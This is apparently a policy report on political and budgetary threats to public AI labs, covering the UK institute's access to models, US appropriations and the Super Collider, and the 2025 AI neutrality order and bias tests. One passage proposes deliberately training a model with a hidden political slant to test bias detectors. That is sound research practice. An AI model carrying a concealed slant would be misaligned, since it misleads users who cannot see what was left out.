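The most serious interference so far came from the US government. In September 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute their new models until US agencies had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relays Politico's account of the request and notes that this was the second time that month the institute had missed out on an Anthropic model. The institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, so it depends on goodwill, mostly from American firms.

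A US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model and that "they're American companies". The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before sharing the models with partners, according to the Reuters report *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). That concern is reasonable if a model can find weaknesses nobody has fixed yet. But the companies released Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to the public on 22 September, so the British testers apparently had to wait while customers were already using them.

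According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the White House dropped its request after 17 days. On 12 October Britain's AI minister confirmed that the institute was evaluating the latest models, following work with the developers and the US government.

A British lab that trained its own models would always have models to study, which is a real argument for building one. But it would still need chips, and American export controls could cut off its supply, much as a request to two companies cut off access to the models.

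Dependence on companies can also produce product pressure inside a public body. The press release from DSIT (2025) on the renaming also announced a partnership with Anthropic on using AI in public services, so the government was partnering with a company whose models it tested. In October 2026 the government accepted up to £200 million of model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for a new biosecurity lab, in addition to £100 million of public money for the lab itself. Nobody has shown that such deals softened a test result, but an institute that needs a company's cooperation has a reason to soften its criticism of that company's products.

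### Steady, or just lucky?

The institute kept working through a change of governing party, two changes of prime minister and the abolition of its department, and its planned budget grew. De Zoete, one of the directors who wrote to Burnham, had advised Sunak on AI, which suggests that Labour did not treat the institute's founders as enemies. Perhaps competent staff, multi-year budget plans and a habit of cross-party support can do much of what a statute would do.

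Nobody in power has yet wanted to stop the institute's work. Rishi Sunak created it, Keir Starmer's government saw it as part of national security, and Andy Burnham has made AI safety a priority for Britain's presidency of the G20. The American institute also looked secure under the president who created it. A hostile British prime minister could give the UK institute a new remit by ministerial statement, without a vote in Parliament.

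For now, the institute's popularity may be the bigger danger, because a series of sensible requests from people who admire it could lead to mission drift. Burnham has asked the institute to publish details of new international standards and has offered its expertise to other countries. Its staff also work on incident response. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching the technical staff.

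### Answers to the five questions

Ministers changed the institute's name, removed bias and free speech from its focus, and added criminal misuse. The US government interrupted the institute's access to models. No published evidence shows that anyone altered any of the institute's findings.

Kyle announced the renaming before he explained it to Parliament, and Burnham moved the institute within days of taking office. Neither change appears to have stopped research for long, so acting quickly did less damage than it did in Washington.

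Outsiders could read about the British decisions in speeches, letters and official statements, but they learned of the American request from a leak to Politico. They also cannot tell how many test results the institute keeps private.

Access to new models returned after 17 days. The narrower remit has been in place since February 2025, and the government has shown no sign of restoring research on bias.

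Kyle and Burnham acted openly, but by executive decision rather than legislation. The American request was informal, and British voters cannot hold the White House to account at an election as they can a prime minister.

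## Annual budgets and the cancelled Superconducting Super Collider

The British institute has a budget plan to 2030, but the director of an American government laboratory usually cannot plan with confidence past 30 September, when the financial year ends. After that date, the laboratory needs a new law to keep spending.

### How money reaches an American laboratory

Congress approves a programme and its funding separately. An authorisation sets up the programme, gives it duties and names a sum that Congress may provide later. The money itself comes from an appropriation, which can be much smaller. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorised about $81 billion over five years for the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the research at American universities. The act itself provided almost none of that, according to *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* (Widder,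 2026). After inflation, NSF's 2026 appropriation was worth about the same as its 2006 one.

Congress is supposed to pass twelve appropriation bills before 1 October each year, but it almost never does. It usually passes a stopgap law instead, which funds agencies at roughly the previous year's level and normally forbids new projects. The current stopgap expires on 11 December 2026. In late November the annual bills were still unfinished, and senators were discussing another stopgap until February or March (Trapnell 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). A director who had planned to start a bigger training run in October could still be waiting in the spring.

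If Congress passes no funding bill, the government shuts down, and agencies must send home most staff whose work does not protect life or property. During the 43-day shutdown that began on 1 October 2025, NSF and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, stopped issuing new grants. Missing the December deadline would cause the third lapse in funding in 2026. A laboratory run by a contractor can often stay open for some weeks on money it has already received. This is an advantage of the contract model, which the Federation of American Scientists prefers.

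After an appropriation passes, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) releases the money in instalments. Congress can still rescind what remains, as it did in July 2025 with about $9 billion, including the money for public broadcasters. A 1974 law restricts the executive branch from withholding money that Congress has appropriated.

### The Super Collider

The Superconducting Super Collider was supposed to be a 54-mile ring of magnets in a tunnel near Waxahachie, Texas. Its design energy was nearly three times that of CERN's later Large Hadron Collider, according to Riordan, Hoddeson and Kolb's history of the project. President Ronald Reagan approved it in 1987.

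The collider's estimated cost rose quickly. Early descriptions put it at a little over $4 billion, and in 1989 the Washington Post reported on its front page that technical problems could add 30%, according to AIP's *Looking Back* (1993). The official estimate later passed $8 billion. Jeffreys's *Super Boondoggle* (1992), a paper from the libertarian Cato Institute, used a figure of $11 billion and urged Congress to cancel the project.

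Some of this growth came from omissions in the first estimate. Roy Schwitters, the laboratory's former director, told the Texas television station KIII that the designers had left out important parts because they expected to build at Fermilab, an existing laboratory near Chicago. Widening the tube that carried the protons by one centimetre added another $1 billion. Scientific American's *The Supercollider That Never Was* describes an Energy Department report that found about $1.1 billion of further omissions, including $500 million for the detectors needed to record collisions. Managers also never fully set up a system to track costs and schedules, so they could not foresee large overruns.

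A low first estimate makes a project easier to approve, but legislators who vote on its budget every year learn the real cost gradually and can change their minds at each vote.

The House of Representatives first voted to end the project in June 1992, by 232 to 181, but the Senate saved it. President George H. W. Bush, a Texan, had supported it strongly. Bill Clinton, who succeeded him in January 1993, supported it too, but he had promised to reduce the deficit, and he stretched out the construction schedule, which lowered the annual cost but raised the total. In June 1993 the House, with more than 100 new members, voted against the collider again, by 280 to 150, and the Senate again voted to continue. In October the House rejected a compromise bill that included the money, and two days later negotiators from both chambers ended the project in a two-hour meeting. AIP's *It's Over* (1993)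 reported that the decision surprised many people in Washington, though the House had voted against the project three times.

By the time Congress cancelled the collider, the federal government and Texas had spent over $2 billion, and contractors had dug 14 miles of tunnel. The laboratory had about 2,000 staff. Some found jobs at other laboratories, and others left physics for fields such as finance. An investor later planned to turn the site into a data centre but never did, and a chemical company bought the buildings in 2012. That year CERN announced the discovery of the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists had also planned to look for with the Texas machine.

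Riordan and colleagues point out that CERN's collider also had serious early problems. It survived them, perhaps partly because CERN's member states commit to contributions by treaty and no single parliament could cancel it. CERN's other advantages included an experienced staff and an existing tunnel that it reused.

The cancellation looks like democratic accountability, because legislators voted on the record after years of argument about real failures. It was also very wasteful, since Congress paid for a large part of a machine and got no physics from it.

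### Cuts that Congress did not vote for

Congress mostly protected science funding in 2025 and 2026, and the executive made most of the cuts. The administration asked for a 57% cut to NSF in the 2026 financial year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*. Congress refused this and most of the other deep cuts, Zhang (2026) reported, and slightly increased the budget of NIST, the parent agency of the American testing centre. For 2027 the White House has proposed a cut to NIST's own programmes that APS News (2026) calculated at 28%.

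By the time Congress refused, agencies had already ended many grants. NIH terminated over 1,800 between February and June 2025, following presidential orders against "equity-related" projects. In August 2025, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, concluded that the health department had broken the 1974 law by withholding the funds. NIH awarded about $8 billion less from February to June than in the same months a year earlier, Healthcare Dive reported. At NSF, a cost-cutting team called DOGE initiated terminations, and the White House also marked awards to be cut. Those roles became clearer only in October 2026, through documents described in FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* (2026).

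Delays in spending had a similar effect in 2026, with less publicity. By the middle of the financial year, NIH had spent only 15% of its $38 billion on grants and contracts, according to *What is “Slow Spending”?* by the AAU, an association of leading research universities that depend on this money. NSF withheld $1.4 billion over the year, about a fifth of its main research budget, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026).

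Money also moved between fields. Congress had directed that no NSF directorate fall more than 5% below its 2024 level. Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, found that NSF's research account was the same size in 2024 and 2026, but that the six traditional research directorates together lost 16% and social science lost 40%, while the technology directorate gained 46%. According to Eos, unnamed sources told the journal Science they suspected that the agency was freeing up money for X-Labs, a new $1.5 billion programme for independent research teams.

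A publicly funded AI safety lab could realistically drift from its mission even if Congress appropriated every dollar it requested. Officials could move 40% of the funding for the team studying deception in models to a team building tools for government offices, and the lab's total budget would look unchanged.

### Can anyone make a president spend?

Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, a president who wants to cancel an appropriation must ask Congress. The executive may hold the money for 45 days while Congress considers the request, and must release it if Congress does not agree. In a "pocket rescission", the president sends the request so late in the fiscal year that the money expires before the 45 days are up.

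In August 2025, Trump cancelled $4.9 billion of foreign aid through a pocket rescission, a request to cancel funds made so late in the financial year that they expire before Congress acts. The Supreme Court let the cancellation stand, reasoning that the plaintiffs probably had no right to sue. The UnPopulist's *Trump Unilaterally Cancels Congressionally Approved Spending on Immigration Services* (2026) explains that the Court did not decide whether the tactic was legal. On 25 September 2026, with five days left in the financial year, Trump used it again on roughly $800 million in 11 accounts, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Administration Again Illegally Impounds Federal Funds*.

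GAO has held since 2018 that the act does not allow a president to withhold money until it expires. OMB disagrees. The act lets a president withhold money for 45 days after asking Congress to rescind it and does not expressly forbid a late request, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pocket Rescissions and the Impoundment Control Act*. Legislative Procedure's *Pocket Rescissions Are Not Illegal* adds that the act forbids delaying money past the end of the year but exempts money that the president has asked to rescind. This is a serious argument from the wording, but if it is right, a president can cancel any appropriation with an expiry date by waiting until mid-August. It is hard to believe that Congress meant to allow this in a law it passed to stop impoundment. The administration also considers the whole act unconstitutional, and the Supreme Court has not ruled on that,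 as The Conference Board's *Policy Backgrounder* notes.

The act lets the head of GAO sue, but GAO has only an acting head. According to a Politico report collected by the budget blog fedbudgetguy, Susan Collins, the Republican chair of the Senate Appropriations Committee, said the acting head was understandably wary of suing without direct approval from Congress. New lawsuits had limited success in September 2026, when a judge temporarily stopped $56 million in housing money from expiring.

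Since 2020 federal guidance has let agencies end a grant that no longer serves "program goals or agency priorities", where other laws allow it. The Congressional Research Service's *Litigation Over the Trump Administration’s Grant Terminations* (2026) describes the lawsuits that followed. The Supreme Court has sent challenges to an agency's policies to ordinary federal courts and demands for continued payment to the Court of Federal Claims, as The Regulatory Review's *Misframing the Trump-Era Appropriations Battles* (2026) explains. The Court of Federal Claims can award money but generally cannot order an agency to restart a project. A laboratory operating under a government contract would probably have to bring its claim for money there too, and might not win until two years after its researchers had left.

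Courts traditionally avoided these disputes because Congress had a faster remedy. Bagenstos (2026), in *The Crisis of Appropriations Law*, argues that the system relied on agencies' fear that Congress would punish them in the next year's bill. Yearly votes therefore also let a friendly Congress defend a laboratory from a hostile president, but only if the president cares about the punishment.

### What a short gap does to staff

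*Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (2024) measures the damage from much smaller interruptions than these. The study linked university payment records to tax and census data. It compared staff in laboratories where an NIH grant lapsed for more than 30 days before renewal with staff in laboratories where the grant was renewed on time, tracking both groups before and after.

In laboratories with only one major NIH grant, a funding gap made workers about three percentage points, or 40%, more likely to no longer have a job in the US. Roughly half of those people seem to have left the country permanently. Gaps longer than 90 days did no more harm than shorter ones, which suggests most of the damage comes early. In laboratories with several major grants, gaps had no measurable effect on employment.

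The overall effect was modest, since gaps accounted for about 5% of the cases in the sample where people were not working in the US. AI researchers would probably react differently. Few would be unemployed for long, because companies would hire them at several times their government salary, and the public lab would have trouble rehiring them.

### The chances of surviving five years

Suppose a five-year programme must win a funding vote every year, with a 90% chance each time. If the votes are independent, its chance of winning all five is 0.9^5, or about 59%. At 80% a year, which may look fairly safe, the chance falls to about 33%, so the programme is more likely than not to be cancelled before it finishes.

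Annual votes are not fully independent, because mostly the same people cast them. Suppose half of all programmes have allies in power and a 98% chance of surviving each vote, while the other half have an 82% chance. The average chance of surviving the first vote is still 90%, but the average chance of surviving five years rises from 59% with independent votes to 64%, because it is 90% for programmes with allies and 37% for the rest. At the extreme, if the first vote settled all the later ones, the five-year chance would be 90%.

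So the simple calculation probably exaggerates the danger for an average programme, but the danger is concentrated around elections. If a programme's budget has passed easily three times, its director has learned mainly that the current Congress and president support it.

Multi-year funding reduces the number of votes a project must survive. If a project has a 90% chance of winning each vote, facing two votes instead of five raises its chance of survival from 59% to 81%, though each vote might be harder to win because more money depends on it. The Congressional Research Service explains that Congress can also make money available until an agency has spent it. A pocket rescission does not work on such money because it cannot expire, but Congress could still rescind it and OMB could still release it slowly.

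### A flat budget at the frontier

A public frontier lab could win every annual funding vote and still fail at its job if its budget stayed flat. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. If that growth continued, a flat budget that just covered one frontier training run in the lab's first year would cover 42% of one in the second year, 17% in the third and 3% in the fifth. The lab's models would still improve as chips and methods did, but they would fall further behind the frontier models it was supposed to study.

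Anthropic's spending on computing has grown even faster since 2023, though much of that growth comes from serving customers, which a safety lab would do less of.

The collider's estimated cost roughly doubled in about five years, and that increase did more than anything else to discredit the project. If a frontier lab's costs grew 2.4-fold a year, they would double in under ten months even if its managers made no mistakes. A stopgap budget at last year's level would give the lab less than half of what it had planned to spend. Politicians may be more generous to AI than to particle physics. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the White House's science adviser told Congress that federal research funding would fall in 2027, while the government pledged $5 billion for AI in science. But opponents would still have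 a chance to object each year when the lab needed another huge increase.

### Bad projects and private money

Defenders of yearly votes can reply that Congress was right to cancel the collider. Its managers had lost track of the costs, and a guaranteed budget would have made that easier to hide. Voters also have reason to want a quick way to stop a laboratory that builds dangerous AI models.

This is a good argument for being able to stop a project, but stopping one does not require a yearly deadline. Congress could fund the laboratory up to a milestone, such as a trained model and a published set of safety tests, and get an independent cost review before paying for the next stage. In any case, officials chose which NIH grants to terminate in 2025 mainly by subject, not by how well the projects were run.

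Private money can disappear just as fast. The FTX Future Fund had committed more than $100 million to AI safety and other causes by November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed. The fund's whole staff resigned within days. Investors in AI companies can also stop investing, but a company can look for new investors or live on its revenue, while a national laboratory usually has a single funder. The NIH study suggests that this difference matters, since laboratories with several grants were unharmed by the funding gaps. A public safety lab funded by several governments, or by a government and a large endowment, would have some of the same protection.

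### Answers to the five questions

Congress ended the collider's research completely. At the science agencies, officials ended individual projects and moved money between fields.

The collider's staff had sixteen months of warning between the first House vote against the project and its cancellation. By contrast, grant holders in 2025 often learned by letter that their funding had already stopped, and the 2026 pocket rescission came five days before the funds expired.

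Anyone could follow the votes on the collider. It took much longer to find out who had chosen the NSF grants, and people can detect slow spending only by comparing the totals with those of earlier years.

Nobody revived the collider, but some recent cancellations have been brief. In January 2026 the health department restored roughly $2 billion in mental health and addiction grants a day after sending termination letters. The foreign aid money cancelled in 2025, however, expired.

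Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider by statute, but the recent cuts came mostly through letters, delays and internal transfers. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found several of them illegal but could not reverse them.

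## The 2025 US order on ideological neutrality in AI bought by the government

A government can influence a model's answers by refusing to buy models whose answers it dislikes, even if it doesn't own or fund the lab that built them. In July 2025 President Trump made political neutrality a condition of selling language models to federal agencies. The rule mainly covers private companies' products, but it shows what happens when American politicians write down how a model should talk about politics. Officials also had to decide what to do about models that agencies build themselves.

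### What the order requires

Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 July 2025. He wrote that ideologies built into AI models can distort their output, and that "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) was among the most destructive. His definition of DEI in AI covers suppressing facts about race or sex, but also the mere "incorporation" of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism.

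Trump gave three examples without naming the companies. One model had changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in pictures. Another had refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but had made them for people of other races. In the third example, a model had responded that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

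Agencies may now buy only language models that developers built according to two principles:

- **Truth-seeking.** A model must answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** A model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

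The last exception makes the neutrality principle partly a disclosure rule. Trump told the White House budget office, OMB, to let sellers comply by disclosing such judgments, for example by publishing the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation). Read literally, this would let a company tell its model to favour one party, as long as it also told users.

The order binds the heads of federal agencies, including the military departments and wholly owned government corporations. It does not restrict what companies sell to other customers, whereas China's content rules cover chatbots offered to the public. Trump asked the Office of Management and Budget to make exceptions "as appropriate" for national security systems.

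### The budget office's memo

OMB issued its guidance, memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), on 11 December 2025, three weeks late. In it, OMB director Russell Vought exempted national security systems completely but encouraged agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable. He also dropped the words "such as DEI" when he restated the neutrality principle.

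Every seller must provide an acceptable use policy, user guides, a model card or similar summary of how the developer trained and tested the model, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. Companies already publish most of this. For riskier uses, an agency can also ask for system prompts, a description of what the safety filters block, the results of political bias tests, and details of any changes the developer made to comply with foreign regulations. Vought advised agencies to avoid demanding the model's weights where possible.

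Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Their contracts are supposed to make compliance "material" to payment, so that an agency can end a contract if the seller refuses to fix a violation. Under the order, the seller then pays for removing the model. The memo expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

### From DEI to "reasonable efforts"

In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many other agencies use, published a draft clause titled *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The draft was stricter than the order in one respect, because it banned intentional ideological judgments even if the developer disclosed them. A separate provision would have stopped models from refusing government requests because of a company's own policies.

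The draft went through two rounds of public comment. CGP (2026), an association of government contractors, pointed out that most of its members resell or build on other companies' models and cannot guarantee those models' neutrality. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, joined three other civil society organisations in asking GSA to remove the "ill-defined" principles. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia also had major objections.

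GSA conceded much of this. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the final clause, which became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October 2026.

| Subject | March draft | Clause since October |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The seller's duty | "Commercial efforts" to follow both principles | "Reasonable efforts" to make the model factual, objective and open about uncertainty |
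| Ideological judgments | Banned, with DEI as the named example of a dogma | No explicit ban |
| Government tests | May cover "unsolicited ideological content" | The same |
| Suspending use | Until the seller fixes the problem | At any time |
| Removal costs after termination | Seller pays reasonable costs | Seller pays up to 25% of the value of the affected order |

Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, said "Hallelujah" about the removal of most references to the principles. In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), she calls the requirement technically and contractually unworkable. GSA could not drop it entirely because the order still binds the agency. Sellers must still hand over, on request, their methods of testing for "unbiased AI principles".

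Other departments kept closer to the original. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (May 2026) contains a clause requiring sellers to test their models for political bias and fix any bias the government finds, at their own expense. If they don't, the department can withhold payment or end the contract. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the Pentagon issued contract templates on 20 October 2026 and told its buyers that compliance was mandatory, although they could adapt the wording to each purchase.

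No agency is publicly known to have refused or ended a contract under the order. This is weak evidence that none has, because an agency can quietly choose another bidder, and a seller has no reason to publicize a complaint about bias.

### Three neutral answers to one question

Suppose someone asks a model whether immigrants without legal status increase crime in the United States. The model could give any of these answers:

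- **The research summary.** Most studies find that these immigrants have lower conviction rates than people born in the US, although the data are patchy because few states record offenders' immigration status.
- **The debate.** Supporters of strict enforcement argue that every crime by someone with no right to be in the country was preventable. Opponents cite the low conviction rates, and add that fear of deportation keeps victims from calling the police. The model gives each side a paragraph and reaches no verdict.
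- **The clarification.** More people commit more crimes in total, even if each of them is less likely to offend. The model explains this and asks whether the user means the number of crimes or the rate.

Nothing in these answers is false. The research summary fits the truth-seeking principle best, but a supporter of deportation could fairly complain that it leaves out the argument about preventable crimes. The debate treats both sides equally, but could leave a reader thinking that the studies are evenly split. The clarifying question offends nobody, but doesn't give the user the fact they wanted. The
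 terms "illegal immigrants" and "undocumented immigrants" are also a problem, since each sounds partisan to people who prefer the other.

Trump's two principles lead to different answers here, and neither he nor Vought said which should take priority. The Energy Department's more specific clause requires that a model's default answers not "disadvantage any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". Taken literally, this would rule out many true statements, because parties sometimes hold views that the evidence contradicts.

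### How companies measure neutrality

OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias in the months after the order. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each question that range from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. Another model, GPT-5 thinking, marks each answer from 0 to 1 for five faults:

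1. dismissing the user's political view
2. amplifying the user's political view
3. stating political opinions as the model's own
4. covering only one side where several legitimate views exist
5. refusing to discuss politics without good reason

The older models GPT-4o and o3 scored up to 0.107 and 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Bias was small for neutral questions, moderate for charged ones, and greatest for strongly charged liberal ones. OpenAI also applied the test to a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than one answer in 10,000 showed any political bias, partly because most people aren't asking about politics.

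Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses pairs of requests instead. For example, a model might write one persuasive essay for the Democrats' health policy and another for the Republicans'. Anthropic ran 1,350 such pairs across 150 topics. An automated grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked whether the two responses were similarly deep, engaged and well supported. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of cases, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%. The companies have since released newer models, so these scores are weak evidence about the models agencies buy now.

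The tests would probably treat the immigration answers differently. Anthropic's test would ask for one essay arguing that these immigrants increase crime and another arguing that they don't. A model that writes in the spirit of the debate should do well, but one that sticks to the research summary could lose marks, because the grader looks for similarly strong evidence in both essays and the model would find more for one than for the other. OpenAI's test penalises one-sided answers only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist", so the result for the research summary would depend on whether the grader thinks this is such a topic. Either test might count the clarification as a refusal if the grader decides the model is avoiding the question.

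Graders disagree about such cases too. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed on 92% of Anthropic's pairs, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise, but two models can agree because they share a bias. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the graders' results differed most for Llama 4, and GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful but did not do what the user had asked.

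Both tests also leave out a type of bias that many conservatives care about. A model can write equally good essays for both parties and still pick the left-wing option most of the time when a user forces it to choose. Anthropic acknowledges that other measures of bias might give quite different results and that there is no agreed definition of political bias.

### The supporters' case

The problem Trump described was real. Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from making pictures of people in February 2024 after it produced historical images much like those described in the order. OpenAI found in its own test that charged liberal questions distorted answers more than charged conservative ones did. In Anthropic's test, one major company's model treated the two sides unevenly about a third of the time. Civil servants who use a model to summarise public comments on a new regulation need it to be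 fair to people on both sides.

Buyers also routinely specify what they want. An agency can require that the cars it buys have four doors without regulating the car industry, and it can reasonably require that a chatbot not lecture taxpayers. Trump told OMB to avoid over-prescription and to account for technical limits, and Vought asked mainly for documents that companies already had. The disclosure rules would be useful under any president, because citizens who deal with a government chatbot ought to be able to read its instructions.

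### The critics' case

The order is itself one-sided, since DEI is the only ideology it names. An even-handed order could also have listed faults such as flattering a particular leader or denying well-established science. Developers can infer from the order which complaints this administration is likely to make. A developer could lose a contract because its model mentions systemic racism, but probably not for an equally slanted answer in the other direction.

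The clause's vague wording increases the risk of political misuse. The law firm Baker Botts warned that the March draft had no standard for distinguishing "ideological content" from a legitimate safety measure, and that officials could treat a company's tests for racial bias as prohibited ideology. A growing number of state laws require such tests. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that the phrase "unsolicited ideological content", which is still in the final clause, could become code for whatever content officials decide to reject. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final clause left less room for political misuse than the drafts did, but still some.

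Critics also object that sellers largely assess themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic each designed their own test, chose the questions and used their own model as the main grader. Anthropic did publish its questions and grading instructions, and it reported slightly higher scores for two competitors than for Claude. Government tests would be more independent, but the March draft let GSA keep its benchmarks secret even from the sellers. Some secrecy may be justified, since developers could train a model to pass a test they had seen. But the public would then have to trust that the officials who wrote the test were neutral.

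Perhaps the biggest worry is that companies will change their models for everyone. Training a separate model for the government is expensive, so a developer with an angry federal customer might adjust the model that all its users share. The timing of OpenAI's and Anthropic's announcements looks suspicious. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) noted that companies still didn't know how to comply with the order when OpenAI published its results, and Fortune (2025) described Anthropic's announcement in the context of the administration's campaign against "woke AI".

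There is little evidence for this, though. Anthropic says it has trained Claude on traits related to political even-handedness since early 2024 and has reported bias results since February 2025, months before the order. Companies can also write a different system prompt for government users, which is cheaper than retraining, and Anthropic found that system prompts noticeably affect even-handedness. Still, a company that did retrain its public model to please officials would be unlikely to announce it, and its customers would have trouble detecting the change.

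### Whose speech is a model's answer?

A private developer that dislikes the neutrality clause can decline the contract and keep selling to other customers. It can sue if officials then punish it. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a ruling of 27 August 2026 in a dispute over the military's terms of use for Anthropic's models. Judge Rita Lin held that the Pentagon could stop buying from Anthropic, but could not punish the company for refusing the terms and criticising the government by telling military contractors to avoid unrelated business with it. *supply chain risk* (Gellis and Masnick, 2026) quotes her finding that this punishment was unlawful retaliation under the First Amendment, which protects free speech.

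This protection is not secure. A federal appeals court in Washington backed the Pentagon's removal of Anthropic from its supply chain under a procurement security law, and Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* predicts that contractors will become more careful about publicising such disputes. But a private company at least has a constitutional argument. In a 2013 case about funding to fight HIV abroad, the Supreme Court ruled that the government can set conditions on the programme it pays for but cannot use the money to control what an organisation says outside that programme. A developer could use this argument against a demand to retrain its public model, though it would work less well against a specification for the copy that an agency buys.

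A government lab may have no such argument, because of the "government speech" doctrine. The First Amendment stops the government from censoring other people, but it does not require the government to be neutral when it speaks for itself. A health agency can run advertisements against smoking without also funding advertisements for it. In 2015 the Supreme Court let Texas reject a licence plate with a Confederate flag, because it considered the plates the state's own speech. If the answers of a publicly owned model count as government speech, officials could order it to praise their immigration policy, and users would have no free-speech right to a different answer.

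Courts might not extend the doctrine that far. In 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that the flags private groups raised outside Boston's city hall were not the city's speech, mainly because the city had done almost nothing to control their messages. The Court also considered the history of the practice and who the public would think was speaking. A language model is hard to classify because it writes a new answer to each question, which no official has read in advance, but its developers have spent months shaping how it responds.

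The Court's emphasis on control creates a perverse incentive, because the more closely ministers dictate a model's answers, the stronger their legal argument for being allowed to do so. If ministers left a lab's model alone, the government would struggle to claim its answers as official speech, because its position would resemble Boston's in the flagpole case.

Researchers at the lab would have limited rights as well. The Supreme Court held in 2006 that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties, though it left open whether this covers academic research. A scientist hired to train the model could resign if ordered to slant it, but probably could not win a free-speech case over a refusal to do so. If a university ran the lab under contract, its staff would not be government employees, but in 1991 the Court let the government stop doctors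 in a publicly funded family planning programme from advising patients about abortion. Congress or an agency might be able to attach similar limits to a publicly funded model.

The usual defence of the doctrine is that voters can punish a government for what it says. That works for a licence plate, which everyone can see, but it would not work for a model that leaves one argument out of its answers, because users would not know what they had missed.

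### Rules for a lab that builds its own models

A public safety lab could currently avoid most of the order's requirements. Vought's memo lets agencies decide whether to apply them to models they develop themselves, though he still expects documentation of how the agency trained and evaluated such a model, what controls it has and how its developers respond to feedback. The memo also exempts work on general methods for testing AI, which would be a large part of a safety lab's job.

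The Energy Department has exempted its management and operating contracts from the rules for now, citing "the complexities of applying this policy" to research and development. Most of the national laboratories run under such contracts, so a frontier lab with the same arrangement would also be exempt. But the department has promised further guidance, and officials could end the exemption with another letter.

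Applying the neutrality principle to research models would be a serious mistake. Researchers can check whether a test detects hidden bias by training a model with a secret political slant and running the test on it. This involves intentionally encoding a partisan judgment and hiding it from the user, which the order forbids in models that agencies buy. Any content rule for a public lab should therefore cover only models that the lab releases to the public or to other agencies.

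The lab would also lack a private seller's best defence, which is having other customers. A company that found the March draft unacceptable could threaten to leave the federal market, and GSA had reason to listen because agencies want the best models. A lab that gets its whole budget from one government could not credibly make that threat. It might comply before anyone asked, for example by avoiding research on racial bias in models, which Britain's institute has already dropped.

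### Answers to the five questions

The order changed purchasing rules and contracts. There is no public evidence that it changed any particular model's answers, or that an agency stopped using a model because of its answers.

The order took effect slowly, which gave companies time to prepare and object. OMB issued its memo 20 weeks after the order, and GSA's clause became mandatory almost 15 months after it.

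Outsiders could read the order, the memo and the successive drafts. They will find it much harder to learn what the government's own tests contain, how agencies use them, or whether a developer has adjusted its model to pass them.

GSA withdrew its explicit ban on ideological judgments less than seven months after proposing it. The order is still in force, and OMB's memo will lapse in December 2027 if nobody renews it.

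The executive branch issued the rules publicly, without a vote in Congress, and a later president could replace DEI with a different forbidden ideology. Enforcement could be much less formal, since an official may need only a phone call to persuade a seller to change one of its AI's answers before its contract comes up for renewal.

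## Language models funded or supervised by states

The US neutrality order works through purchasing, whereas Switzerland funds language models itself and China has legal power over what public chatbots may output. Comparing Switzerland and China helps separate the effects of public money from those of political control over content.

### Switzerland pays and researchers decide

Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built the language model Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and released it in September 2025. According to EPFL's paper *Apertus*, the model and some related ones received over 10 million chip-hours on CSCS's Alps supercomputer and money from the ETH Board, which supervises the federal universities. The computing time is similar to that of the European consortium of 20 institutions, so it is worth tens of millions of dollars at most. The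 Swiss government appoints the board, so ministers could influence the project through it, but there is no public sign that they have.

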